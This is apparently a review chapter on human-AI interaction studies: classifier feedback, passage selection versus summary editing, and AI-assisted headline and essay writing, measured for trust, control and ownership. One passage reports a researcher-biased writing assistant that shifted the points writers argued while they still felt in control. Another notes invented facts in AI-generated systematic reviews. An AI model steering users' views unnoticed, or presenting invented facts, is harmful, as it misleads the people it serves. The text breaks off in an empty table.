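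Memory could also explain the difference between the tasks, even if subjectivity played no role. People redrew boxes only when the system had made a mistake, so all the extra work drew attention to errors. When revising key words, they could work on any passage, so the extra work also drew attention to correct classifications. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people put equal work into revising correct and incorrect outputs, in both an objective and a subjective task.

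Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly, and that the text system explained its decisions while the face detector did not. The errors may also have differed in how obvious they were. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier studies in which people gave a system lower accuracy estimates if it failed at something easy. Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also reduce use. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex ones, then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, not a significant difference. Obvious errors may therefore damage people's estimates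 of a system more than their willingness to use it.

### Lower perceived accuracy with higher trust

The strongest evidence against the objective and subjective account comes from an experiment that closely resembles the text ones. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails with a classifier that labelled each one as about hockey or baseball. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the labels, and others named the three words that should have decided the label. Half of the participants also saw the words the classifier had relied on. In the first of two studies, which analysed data from 178 people, the classifier labelled 15 of the 20 emails correctly.

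Correcting labels and naming key words both raised trust compared with giving no feedback (F(2, 172) = 4.27, p = 0.015), but naming key words lowered perceived accuracy (F(2, 172) = 4.72, p = 0.010), so trust and perceived accuracy can move in opposite directions in the same people. On the objective and subjective account, correcting labels should have lowered trust and naming words should have been harmless.

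The wording of the questions may explain the difference between the results for perceived accuracy and trust. People rated whether the model "is able to distinguish" the two kinds of email, and whether they "would trust" it to sort them. They had been told that their feedback would go into the model after they finished, so they may have been judging the current model when they rated accuracy and an improved one when they rated trust. If so, they were right to expect an improvement. When the researchers later applied the feedback, accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent to an average of 83.6 per cent with corrected labels and 86.2 per cent with key words.

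Among people who had given the classifier no feedback, 47 per cent still thought it would do better on new emails, and 53 per cent thought it would now get right an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13 per cent explained that it had nothing to learn from. This misconception could have contributed to the rising estimates in the text experiments, including those of people who gave no feedback.

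The effects also depended on how accurate the classifier was. In the second study, with 180 people and a classifier that labeled 18 of the 20 emails correctly, feedback did not affect perceived accuracy. People trusted the classifier less when they had to name key words without seeing the ones it used than when they gave no feedback and saw no explanation. With so few errors to fix, they may have seen the request for detailed corrections as needless work or as a sign that something was wrong.

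### The choice of cases to correct

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which all 605 participants could correct a classifier's labels on 25 photographs of dogs, but different groups saw different photographs. The experiment therefore didn't test whether correcting objective errors causes distrust, although Honeycutt and colleagues also cite it as evidence for this. After a fake update, everyone judged a mixed set of 25 new photographs. People who had trained the classifier on hard photographs changed 22 per cent of its labels in the new set, compared with 11 per cent for those who had trained it on easy ones. They also trusted it less, at 5.23 compared with 5.89 on a seven-point scale.

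This kind of selection is common. In active learning, a standard way to reduce the labeling needed to train a classifier, people label the cases the classifier is least certain about. An insurance analyst who sees only such cases will probably think the classifier is wrong more often than it is, even if making the corrections does not itself affect her opinion.

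## Choosing the passages and editing the text of document summaries

A person who summarises documents with AI can choose which passages the model may use, or edit the summary afterwards. People feel some control either way, but they can find different errors in each case.

### What people can see at each point

In the flood report, the analyst could discard unsuitable passages but could not see how the model would use the rest. Keeping a passage does not guarantee that its content will reach the summary. When she edited the summary, she could not tell from the wording alone whether a source supported it. Editing without the sources can still reveal some problems, such as contradictory sentences or a figure that looks too high.

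Removing a passage from the selection usually means generating the summary again, which can alter sentences that were already right and overwrite earlier corrections, whereas correcting one sentence leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. It therefore makes sense to select passages before editing the text, although people often don't know which passages they need until they read the draft.

### An invented example with forty passages

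Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search for the analyst's report on flood cover returns 40 passages of about 300 words each, and that eight of them matter. Without human input, the system uses ten passages, including six of the eight, and writes a 250-word summary with 12 statements, one of which no passage supports. The system has made three kinds of mistake: it has left out two passages that matter, used four that don't, and added an unsupported statement.

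| What the analyst does | Words to read | Two missing passages | Four irrelevant passages | Unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects from the ten passages the system used | 3,000 | Cannot find them | Can remove them | Does not exist yet |
| Selects from all 40 passages | 12,000 | Can add them | Can remove them | Does not exist yet |
| Edits the summary without opening the sources | 250 | Notices only if she knows the subject | Can cut statements that look off the point | Notices only if it looks implausible |
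| Reviews the summary in full against the ten passages | 3,250 | Cannot find them | Can cut the statements that rest on them | Can correct it |
| Reviews the summary in full against all 40 passages | 12,250 | Can add their content | Can cut the statements that rest on them | Can correct it |

The table shows a best case, because it counts every problem as recognised once she has read the relevant text. Even then, she has to read 12,000 words instead of 3,000 to find the two missing passages, because they are among the 30 that the system rejected. At 250 words a minute, that takes 48 minutes instead of 12.

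Choosing passages carefully will not catch the unsupported statement. If she replaces the ten passages with the right eight, the model writes a new summary. If it still adds one unsupported statement in every 12, the new summary is more complete but has the same number of false or doubtful claims. Finding the unsupported statement also takes longer than confirming the others, because she can stop looking once she finds a passage that supports a claim, but she must go through all ten to conclude that none does. Links from each sentence to its source shorten this work.

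The example also has two accuracy rates. Eleven of the 12 statements have support (92 per cent), but the system used only six of the eight relevant passages (75 per cent). An analyst who edits the summary will judge its accuracy by the statements it contains. After a full review against the ten passages, she could truthfully say that every sentence is correct without knowing that a quarter of the relevant passages are missing.

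### What people want from guiding and editing

Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers on systems that help people write and sorted them into five kinds of interaction. They then interviewed 16 people about using each kind to write summaries.

| Interaction | What the person does | Interviewees on efficiency | Interviewees on control |
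|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the output | Sets preferences or picks source text before the model writes | Saves composing and typing | Liked choosing the content, missed being able to edit |
| Selecting or rating | Chooses among finished versions | Saves the most work, for most people | Disliked having no influence on the text |
| Post-editing | Edits a finished draft | Divided: some would rather write from scratch | Satisfied |
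| Interactive editing | Edits a draft that the model keeps updating | Doubtful, because each update needs checking | Liked trying out versions, feared unpredictable changes |
| Writing with assistance | Writes while the model makes suggestions | Often tedious | High over the text, low over when suggestions appear |

The taxonomy classifies chunk selection as a form of guiding the output, along with keywords and settings for style or length, and summary editing as post-editing. It has no separate entry for full review because it covers ways of producing text and excludes papers in which people only evaluate it.

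The interviewees were American freelancers with some experience of editing or summarising. They first summarised two Reddit posts, two news articles and two government bills by hand. Then they tried a prototype of each interaction on one of the news articles. In the guiding prototype, they set the length and style and highlighted the parts of the article that the summary should include.

People liked choosing what mattered, but one pointed out that their control ended once the summary appeared, since "you're stuck with it". Most interviewees wanted at least to proofread the result. How much more control they wanted depended on the document. One would have insisted on more for a summary of a bill, because the task was more serious, while another would have accepted a rough summary of a Reddit post.

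Not everyone who was allowed to edit felt able to. One interviewee described an AI-written summary as an authority that most people would go along with, and another hesitated to make large changes because it felt like going against the AI. This is a particular problem in summary editing, because users see the model's version before forming their own. Interviewees also expected to trust the system less on difficult subjects, where they could not tell whether it had written what they wanted. Users in that position have good reason to check the sources, but they also take the longest to do it.

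Interviewees trusted the guiding prototype most. They felt they understood roughly how it worked because they could change a setting and see what happened. With the other prototypes, they asked how the AI had decided what to include. One person discussing post-editing, for example, wanted to see which parts of the article the summary had emphasised.

However, none of the prototypes contained an AI model. Cheng and colleagues wrote the outputs in advance, and in the last prototype a researcher played the part of the AI, so that a model's errors and delays would not affect people's opinions. Moving the sliders was therefore enough for people to trust a mechanism that did not exist. The interviews are good evidence of what people want and expect from each kind of control, but they cannot show whether that trust would match the accuracy of a real system.

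### Reading the source before the summary

A small comparison suggests that selection changes how people read. *SUMMHELPER* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that combines selection with editing. It highlights the 30 per cent of sentences that a model ranks as most important, and the user accepts or rejects these highlights and adds her own. A second model turns the highlighted text into a summary, which she can edit with the source beside it. When she points at a sentence in the summary, the matching source text appears in bold.

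Six people, asked to imagine they were intern journalists, summarised one news article with this tool and another with a version that only let them edit a finished summary. They took 11.1 minutes on average with the full tool and 7.0 with the editing-only version. They weighed each of the full tool's suggestions and often accepted only part of it, whereas with the editing-only version they typically skimmed the article and accepted the summary with few changes.

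Choosing passages requires a decision about each piece of the source, whereas a person can accept a finished summary with a single decision. This probably explains the difference in reading. Reading the source to choose passages could also help with later editing, because someone who has just read that premiums "may" rise is more likely to notice a summary that says they "will". If so, choosing passages and editing the text are more useful together than the invented example implies.

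The comparison cannot show that selection alone was responsible. The editing-only version used a different summarising model and did not display the matching source text, so people may have checked less because checking was harder. Slobodkin and colleagues also report times, questionnaires and observations but did not score the summaries, so it is unclear whether the extra four minutes improved them. The articles were not long, either. In an earlier test of the tool with six other people, the longer of two articles had about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, and most of the six found the suggested highlights more useful for the longer article. An analyst with 12,000 words of passages might start accepting suggestions as readily as participants in the comparison accepted summaries.

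People would have less to read if they could choose from short descriptions of the passages. Radensky, Weld and colleagues (2024), in *Papers-to-Posts*, tried this with researchers who were writing blog posts about their own papers. A language model condensed each paragraph of the paper into one to three bullet points and chose ten points for each of the post's first four sections. The researchers could change the selection and have the model rewrite a section from the new points and the paragraphs they summarized. In the invented example, with 25-word descriptions of the 40 passages, the user would read 1,000 words instead of 12,000. But the user would then judge each passage by an AI-written description, which may omit the detail that makes the passage important.

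Radensky and colleagues compared this tool with a simpler one that provided an AI-written draft, the text of the paper and a box for giving the model instructions. Both tools let people edit the post by hand. In the laboratory, 20 researchers each used both tools, on different papers. In a field study, 26 people wrote 37 posts in their own time that they aimed to share publicly or with colleagues.

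Every laboratory participant changed the model's selection of points, adding or removing an average of 28 bullet points and 13 paragraphs. They also changed the draft more with the outline than with the simpler tool before they felt comfortable publishing it. The final text differed from the draft by an average of 3,977 inserted, deleted or replaced characters with the outline and 2,764 with the simpler tool. The time taken was about the same, at 46 and 44 minutes.

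Radensky and colleagues call this greater editing power, but the measure counts every changed character, including text that the model wrote and the user pasted in. Someone who ticks two bullet points and accepts a new section has changed hundreds of characters without writing any of them. The result shows that the outline lets people change a draft quickly, but not that they improved it or checked it more closely.

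Comments from people who used the simpler tool fit the idea that editing a draft makes its omissions harder to notice. They most often praised the initial draft, and several described editing or extending it instead of replacing it. Radensky and colleagues suggest that these writers concentrated on the content the model had already chosen because nothing prompted them to consider the alternatives. However, two laboratory participants felt overwhelmed by the number of points in the outline.

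Unlike most professionals, these writers were also summarising their own papers, so they could notice a missing result from memory. An outline might help an analyst with 200 unfamiliar documents more than it helped them, because she could not rely on memory, or it might help her less, because she would be worse at judging which points matter.

### Feeling in control and being satisfied with it

In the *SUMMHELPER* comparison, people rated which version they preferred on a scale from 1 (editing only) to 5 (the full tool). Two statements about control over the content covered how easy it was to decide what went into the summary and to make sure it included everything they wanted. These averaged 4.7, the highest of any group of questions. Ease of use scored 3.6 and ease of learning 3.1, so people noticed little difference in how hard the two versions were to learn. These results are promising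 but tentative, since there were only six participants.

The larger *Papers-to-Posts* studies found a much weaker effect. The table gives median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Statement about the tool or post | Laboratory, outline | Laboratory, simpler tool | Field, outline | Field, simpler tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with that control | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
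| Confidence that the post has all essential information | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the post's quality | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Radensky and colleagues write in their summary that median perceived control rose in the laboratory, but the medians they report are equal. Comparing each person's two ratings shows a slight difference: 11 people felt more control with the outline, seven felt less and two felt the same. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The figures for satisfaction with control are similar, with ten people more satisfied and six less.

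In the field, satisfaction with control was two points higher among people who used the outline, while perceived control had the same median in both groups. Radensky and colleagues suggest that people may have been comfortable leaving some control to the tool in exchange for being able to change the text quickly. That is possible, and people can be more satisfied with their control without feeling that they have more of it. But the researchers had too few participants to test the field differences for significance. They also compared the two groups as if nobody belonged to both, although 11 of the 26 people had used both tools.

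The clearest result was that 11 people in the laboratory were more satisfied with the post they had written using the outline and only two were less satisfied, a significant difference. They were particularly pleased with the content, which 14 rated higher and four lower. The field study found no such difference in median satisfaction. Radensky and colleagues think this may be because field participants had no one-hour limit, so they could keep working with either tool until they liked the result. If that is right, choosing the content mostly saves effort, and it matters most to professionals who are short of time. The writers rated their own posts, so we do not know whether readers would have found the posts more complete or more accurate.

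### Confidence when control improves the output

People may trust a system more after intervening because they enjoy the control or because the output has improved. In *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found large increases in both confidence and quality, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

InsightAgent is an AI system for producing systematic reviews, which gather and summarise all the studies relevant to a research question. It displays the candidate studies as dots on a map, divides them into clusters and sends a separate AI agent to read each cluster. The agents decide which studies to include and gradually combine their findings. They do this without help in the autonomous version, but in the interactive version the user can drag an agent to a study it missed, send it messages, or rewrite its criteria for including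 studies. The user can also trace each conclusion back to the studies behind it. The interactive version therefore lets the user both select studies while the system works and instruct it on what to write.

Nine medical experts tested the system on the topics of 15 published reviews, using only the titles and abstracts of the studies. Each review had between 72 and 7,356 candidate studies. The results below are for the version that ran on the language model GPT-4o.

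| Measure | Autonomous | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies that the system included | 71.1% | 98.5% |
| Included studies that were relevant | 51.9% | 79.8% |
| Quality of the review, out of 100 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| Confidence in the recommendations, out of 5 | 2.8 | 4.2 or 4.5 |
| Ability to guide or correct the agents, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Time taken | A few minutes | About 1.5 hours |

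Qiu and colleagues give the interactive confidence score as 4.2 in their text but 4.5 in their table of questionnaire results. They report a 27.2 per cent rise in quality over the autonomous score, which is about 17 points on the 100-point scale.

The first two rows correspond to the missing and irrelevant passages in the invented example, where the system used 75 per cent of the relevant passages and 60 per cent of those it used were relevant. The experts left almost no studies missing, which suggests that people who know a subject can repair a search if they can see what the system left out. However, they may have been helped by their familiarity with the topics, and some could have read the published review whose list of studies served as the answer key.

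Higher confidence was at least partly justified, since the interactive reviews were better. But the experts had spent an hour and a half on them instead of a few minutes, and people tend to value things they have worked on. The same experts seem to have both steered the system and scored its reviews, so this tendency could also have affected the quality scores. It is harder to explain the counts of relevant studies this way, because they depend on a fixed list.

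Results with a second language model, Llama 3.3, help to separate confidence from quality, though only roughly. With Llama, interaction raised the quality score by 9.3 points, about half the 17.3-point gain with GPT-4o. Yet confidence rose almost as much, by 1.6 points compared with 1.7 according to the table, or by 1.4 with both models according to the text. If confidence depended only on how much the output improved, it should have risen less with Llama. The act of steering may therefore have raised confidence directly, but with nine experts using a five-point scale, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

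Qiu and colleagues also found that experts who intervened more often considered the system more trustworthy. This does not show that intervening caused the trust, because people who already trusted the system may have thought it worth guiding.

A test of individual interventions was more informative. For each of the three kinds of intervention, the researchers took 50 cases and had the system finish the review on its own twice, once from just before the intervention and once from just after it. Participants then scored both versions. Rewriting an agent's criteria noticeably improved the coverage of relevant studies, though people used this control least often. Dragging an agent to a particular study gave a moderate, consistent benefit, mainly by making the review more complete. Chat helped only modestly, partly because some people used it to ask questions rather than to change anything.

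This comes close to measuring actual influence. It also suggests that the number of interventions is a poor guide to influence. During one review, participants dragged agents 15 times, sent 24 messages and rewrote the criteria once. That rewrite could have mattered more than many of the messages, because it changed how the agent judged every study it read afterwards.

Better selection did not remove errors in the writing. In their scores or comments on 59 reports that InsightAgent produced with GPT-4o, the experts identified invented or misrepresented facts in seven reports and too little numerical evidence in 13.

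### Two student theses on retrieval systems

Two theses studied professionals or future professionals using retrieval systems like the one in the flood report. Both studies are small and neither compares levels of oversight, but each adds something the larger studies lack.

In *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, Koghee (2026) had ten law students adjust how a system searched a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The system scored each passage for how many of the question's keywords it contained and for how close it was to the question in meaning. By default, it added 0.7 times the keyword score to 0.3 times the meaning score and dropped any passage that scored below a threshold of 0.2. The students could change the weights and the threshold, but they did not choose passages by hand.

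Two invented passages show how the weights affect ranking. The first repeats the wording of the question and scores 0.8 for keywords and 0.4 for meaning. The second answers the question in different words and scores 0.3 for keywords and 0.9 for meaning. With the default weights, the first gets 0.68 and the second 0.48, so the first ranks higher. If a student swaps the weights, the scores become 0.52 and 0.72, and the second ranks higher. Changing this one setting can reorder every passage in the collection, which gives the user a lot of influence but little ability to predict its effect.

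The students tried to bring the passage with the right answer to the top. The default settings did this for one of their two questions, but they had to experiment for the other. The researcher had also shown them a question for which no setting worked. In interviews before and after the task, the students rated the system's accuracy, its transparency and their trust in it. Koghee concludes that the experience encouraged students to check outputs and to trust the system in a more informed way, but did not necessarily increase their overall trust.

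This contrasts with the interviews by Cheng and colleagues, in which people said that adjusting settings would help them trust the system. One likely reason is that the law students saw the adjustments fail. The demonstration was designed to teach them that no setting guarantees the right answer, so their more cautious comments afterwards are unsurprising. The study had no control group, and interviews and ratings cannot establish how closely the students' trust matched the system's measured accuracy. The thesis is best read as evidence that control over retrieval can teach people about its limits, at least when someone shows them a failure.

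In the Delft master's thesis *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*, Sobha (2024) studied policy experts at the Dutch finance ministry. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the combination of search and writing that the flood report uses. Some experts summarised or compared documents by hand, while others used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and could edit its answers. The chatbot itself chose up to ten passages for each request. Independent experts then rated the results.

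Experts wrote better texts overall by hand than with the chatbot, although the chatbot texts had better structure, spelling and grammar. An editor can judge those qualities without opening the source, and they can make a weak summary look reliable. The experts were still satisfied with the chatbot's efficiency. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the gap in quality may well have narrowed or disappeared since.

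Sobha also measured reliance in two sessions four weeks apart by comparing the chatbot's text with the expert's final version, treating greater similarity as greater reliance. Reliance rose with experience. People may have become less careful, or they may have learned to write better requests and received drafts that needed less editing. Similarity alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures how much people changed the draft and not whether they should have changed it. Measuring overreliance would require knowing which statements in the draft were wrong and counting how many remained in the final version.

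### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares chunk selection, summary editing and full review in one design. The two closest, *SUMMHELPER* and *Papers-to-Posts*, compare editing alone with selection and editing combined, but each also changes other features of the tool. An experiment that varied selection and editing independently could separate their effects.

Neither study included a group that had to check every statement against its source, and neither planted known errors or omissions to see who would find them. We can therefore say with some confidence that people like choosing a summary's content, and more tentatively that choosing it makes them read the source more carefully. The studies did not test whether they then sign summaries with fewer unsupported statements.

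## Writing headlines, pitches and essays with AI

A reader can check a summary against its sources, but a headline or an opinion essay has no single correct version. People who write such texts with AI have to decide whether the AI's wording is good and says what they mean. Researchers who study this kind of writing therefore often measure ownership, the feeling of being the author of a text, as well as trust and sense of control.

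### Four ways to write a headline

The freelancers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed about AI summaries had only tried prototypes with prewritten outputs. Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, tested three of the same kinds of interaction with a working language model, GPT-3.5. They hired 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing, and asked each to produce headlines for the same 20 news articles. Ten people wrote by hand, and ten chose one of three headlines from the model. Another ten first guided the model by picking keywords for its headlines to include, then chose a headline. The last ten did the same but could also edit the headline they chose.

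Twenty other people with experience reviewing or editing headlines ranked six headlines for each article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). These were one headline from each group, the one published with the article, and one the model wrote without human input. The judges considered taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth.

| Method | Average rank | Times ranked last, out of about 400 | Minutes spent writing 20 headlines | Difficulty, 0 to 100 |
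|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.8 | 98 | 37 | 31 |
| Selecting | 3.7 | 75 | 11 | 25 |
| Guiding and selecting | 3.4 | 58 | 14 | 20 |
| Guiding, selecting and editing | 3.4 | 58 | 33 | 20 |
| AI alone | 3.2 | 37 | – | – |
| Published headline | 3.2 | 38 | – | – |

People who guided the model produced better headlines than people who only selected or who wrote by hand. Selecting alone was not significantly better than writing by hand, although Ding and colleagues write in their discussion that every kind of AI help improved quality. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the tests treat about 400 rankings per group as independent when those rankings cover the headlines of only ten people.

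The option to edit more than doubled the writing time and had no detectable effect on quality. Nine of the ten people who had this option used it, and on average they edited 8.5 of their 20 headlines. Most of their changes were small, such as replacing "expulsion" with "penalties" in a headline about unvaccinated soldiers.

Ding and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to correct the model's poor headlines. Their rankings give little support for this, because headlines that people had guided, selected and perhaps edited came last more often than the model's unaided ones. But a headline could rank last without containing an error, and the researchers did not count errors, which could harm a newspaper more than dull headlines would. The result for AI alone also rests on just 20 headlines, so the model may have done well by chance.

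The time savings are uncertain too. When the researchers included the time spent reading the articles, the groups took between 47 and 66 minutes on average, and the differences were not significant. People who only selected headlines read for 45 minutes, compared with 29 for those who wrote by hand. The people selecting headlines may have done some of their thinking while reading. Perceived difficulty did not differ significantly either.

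### Why trust and control did not differ

After the last article, participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I could influence the final headlines for the news articles", and the other was that they trusted the system to help them create good headlines.

| Average rating | By hand | Selecting | Guiding and selecting | Guiding, selecting and editing |
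|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Trust | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Neither rating differed significantly between the groups. Ding and colleagues infer that AI assistance did not harm people's perception of control, but the experiment, with ten people in each group, was too small to establish that. The gap between selecting and writing by hand has a margin of error of about one point either way, so the data are compatible with both no loss of control and a loss of more than a point.

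The researchers had expected people who could edit to feel more in control. They suspect they did not find this because their question didn't specify how much influence or what kind, and people in every group could influence the headlines somehow. The ratings support this suspicion, since people who wrote by hand chose every word yet rated their influence no higher than did people who picked keywords and then a headline from a list. The trust question has a similar problem. People who wrote by hand had no AI to trust but still gave the highest average rating, so they may have been rating the website.

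Ding and colleagues offer other explanations. Each participant used only one method and had nothing to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' interviewees tried every method, which could explain why they complained that selecting gave them no influence over the text. The people who could edit made mostly minor changes, and may have felt that these gave them only minor control. If the model's headlines were good enough, people may not have thought about control at all.

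### Sentences and paragraphs

In longer texts, AI can contribute anything from a word to the whole piece. Dhillon and colleagues (2024) compared sentence suggestions with paragraph suggestions. *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* (Nishal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, writers who edited and adapted paragraph suggestions wrote better texts but felt less ownership and satisfaction than writers who received only sentences.

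This is the most direct evidence so far on intervention granularity in writing, and it suggests that people do not gain ownership simply by working on a text. One likely reason is that a paragraph already contains decisions about which point to make, in what order and with what example, and an editor can reword all of it without changing those decisions. In an essay with 15 sentences in three paragraphs, someone who receives one sentence at a time has 15 chances to change the essay's direction, compared with three for someone who receives whole paragraphs.

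The result also differs from those of the forecasting experiments, in which people were more satisfied when they were allowed to make even small changes. Many people expect an essay to express their own views, which few expect of a forecast of a student's test score.

### Choosing the source passages for an essay

If writers lose their sense of ownership because the AI system makes too many of the decisions, letting them choose its source material might restore some of that feeling. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a form of chunk selection that they call personalisation. Participants read two newspaper articles with opposing views on a topic such as vaping, highlighted what they thought was important, and then wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. They could ask GPT-4.1 for suggestions to insert into the essay. The model used only the highlighted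 passages for one group and both full articles for the other. The researchers told each group how its system worked. They analysed data from 46 people.

| Average | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Share of suggested pieces accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 92% | 71% |
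| Length of the essay | 415 words | 515 words |
| Autonomy, out of 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ownership, out of 7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

People who chose the model's material felt significantly less autonomy and ownership than people who did not. The autonomy score included agreement with a statement about having full control over the content. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the AI had performed.

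Qin and colleagues think that people came to use highlighting for "feeding the AI" rather than for understanding the articles. Someone who highlights nearly half of an article has not selected much. In the group whose highlights mattered, people who highlighted more also accepted more suggestions and felt less ownership. In the other group, people who highlighted more edited more. These correlations fit the explanation, but each group had fewer than 25 people and the researchers examined about two dozen correlations in each, so one or two could be due to chance.

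The averages suggest that the groups differed mainly in how much they wrote themselves. Both groups kept roughly the same amount of AI text, about 380 words in one (92 per cent of 415) and about 365 in the other (71 per cent of 515). But people who used the full articles added about 150 words of their own, compared with about 30 in the other group. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages. If they are right, the lower ownership scores accurately reflected who had written the essay.

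The experiment complicates the case for chunk selection. In the small *SUMMHELPER* comparison, people who chose the content of a summary read the source more carefully and strongly preferred choosing. Qin and colleagues also found longer reading times, but their participants relied more on AI text, possibly because they felt they had done their share of the work before the writing began. An essay, unlike a summary, is also supposed to contain the writer's own argument. The researchers did not score the essays, so the greater reliance on AI text may have made them better or worse.

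Personalisation can also mean matching the AI's style to the writer's, which may have a different effect. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people feel more in control when an AI's suggestions reflect their own voice.

### Trust and self-confidence during a session

Most studies measure trust once, at the end, but *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured it after every exchange with the AI system. The 302 participants had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, and could ask GPT-4.1 for any kind of help. Before each new request, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own (self-efficacy).

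Trust rose by 0.11 points per exchange, and self-efficacy fell by 0.12. People made 4.7 requests on average, so each rating changed by about half a point over a typical session. Self-efficacy fell more slowly among people who trusted the model more.

Although these averages changed, most people's ratings were stable. Park and colleagues counted a rating as changed only if it moved by at least two points, because smaller movements could be noise. By that standard, self-efficacy was stable for 57 per cent of people, ended lower for 28 per cent, and dropped but recovered for 11 per cent. Trust was stable for 76 per cent and ended higher for 16 per cent.

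The two-point rule also means that nobody who starts above 5 on a seven-point scale can count as having increased, because they cannot rise by two points. Self-efficacy started at about 6 on average, which helps explain why only 4 per cent of people ended with higher self-efficacy. The rule also partly explains the researchers' finding that trust grew mainly among people who started with less of it.

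Park and colleagues suggest that self-efficacy fell because people compared themselves with a model that produced polished text faster than they could. But nobody in the study wrote without AI, and a timed essay alone could lower a writer's confidence. The first question was also about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this essay, so part of the initial drop may be due to the topic.

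People whose self-efficacy fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy was stable, and often followed one request for edits with another. Those whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose self-efficacy kept falling. Writers who ask for feedback still decide what to change and how, instead of leaving both decisions to the model as they do when they ask for edits. However, the requests for edits may not have caused the loss of confidence, because people may have asked for edits after they had already lost it.

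People with stable self-efficacy also felt more ownership of the essay and more control over the writing than those whose self-efficacy fell. The stable group's essays overlapped less with the model's text, so their sense of ownership and control at least roughly matched how much they had contributed. Ownership and felt control did not differ significantly between people whose trust in the model rose and those whose trust was stable.

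### Feeling in control while the content shifts

In a study by Bhat and colleagues, writers' sense of control was a poor guide to the AI's influence on them. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written a short statement on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one side, and they told participants this only afterwards. In the interviews, they replayed each writing session and asked people what they had been thinking at particular moments.

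People read suggestions during the pauses in which they would normally have thought of their next point. Many interviewees then asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, not whether it was what they wanted to say, and they often accepted it if they agreed. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others edited the suggestions or added examples from their own lives but kept the suggested point.

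People felt in charge throughout because they could reject or change anything. One noticed that the text had moved away from their original neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could easily have undone it. Another said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions. Some people also became less vigilant. Two said they read the first few suggestions in full but accepted later ones without reading to the end.

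Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from a similar earlier experiment to see whether content shifted on a larger scale. Some participants had an assistant that favoured social media, some had one that criticised it, and the rest wrote without AI. Those with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it on average but finished only 7.5 per cent sooner, which suggests that evaluating the suggestions took up much of the time that using them saved.

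The critical assistant often suggested points about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people who used it wrote more about these subjects than people who wrote alone. The favourable assistant led people to write more about subjects such as global connections. People who used either assistant also covered a narrower range of subjects than those who wrote alone.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a subject multiplied the odds of writing about it by about 4. If 20 per cent of writers would otherwise have mentioned addiction, for example, that would raise the share to about 50 per cent. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20 to 29 per cent. The suggestions therefore seem to influence more than the text that writers accept. Two of the writers interviewed had disagreed with a suggestion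 and argued against it, so they still wrote about its subject.

The odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued each person's text, so someone who had already decided to write about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison between the groups is better evidence because writers did not choose their assistant.

Bhat and colleagues also used a deliberately biased assistant to make any influence easier to observe, so an ordinary one might shift content less. The evidence on whether people felt in control comes from the 19 interviews, but the content measurements come from different people, so the researchers cannot show that the people whose content shifted most felt as much in control as everyone else.

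### What science journalists would hand over

The participants in these essay experiments were writing for a study. Nishal and colleagues instead interviewed 20 current or former freelance science journalists about pitches, the short proposals they send editors to try to sell a story. Freelancers earn nothing from a pitch unless an editor accepts it, so they have good reason to save time on it. But editors also use pitches to judge how well someone thinks and writes.

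The researchers showed the journalists mock-ups of four tools. The first was an open-ended chatbot. The second helped with separate tasks, such as improving the opening or adjusting the tone. The third left the writing to the journalist and flagged possible problems with accuracy, clarity or bias. The fourth matched the journalist's interests with outlets looking for stories and drafted a whole pitch automatically.

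Ten of the 20 preferred the tool that gave feedback. Five preferred the one that drafted pitches, but they valued its ability to find opportunities more than its drafts. The table summarizes their answers.

| Work | What most would let AI do | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
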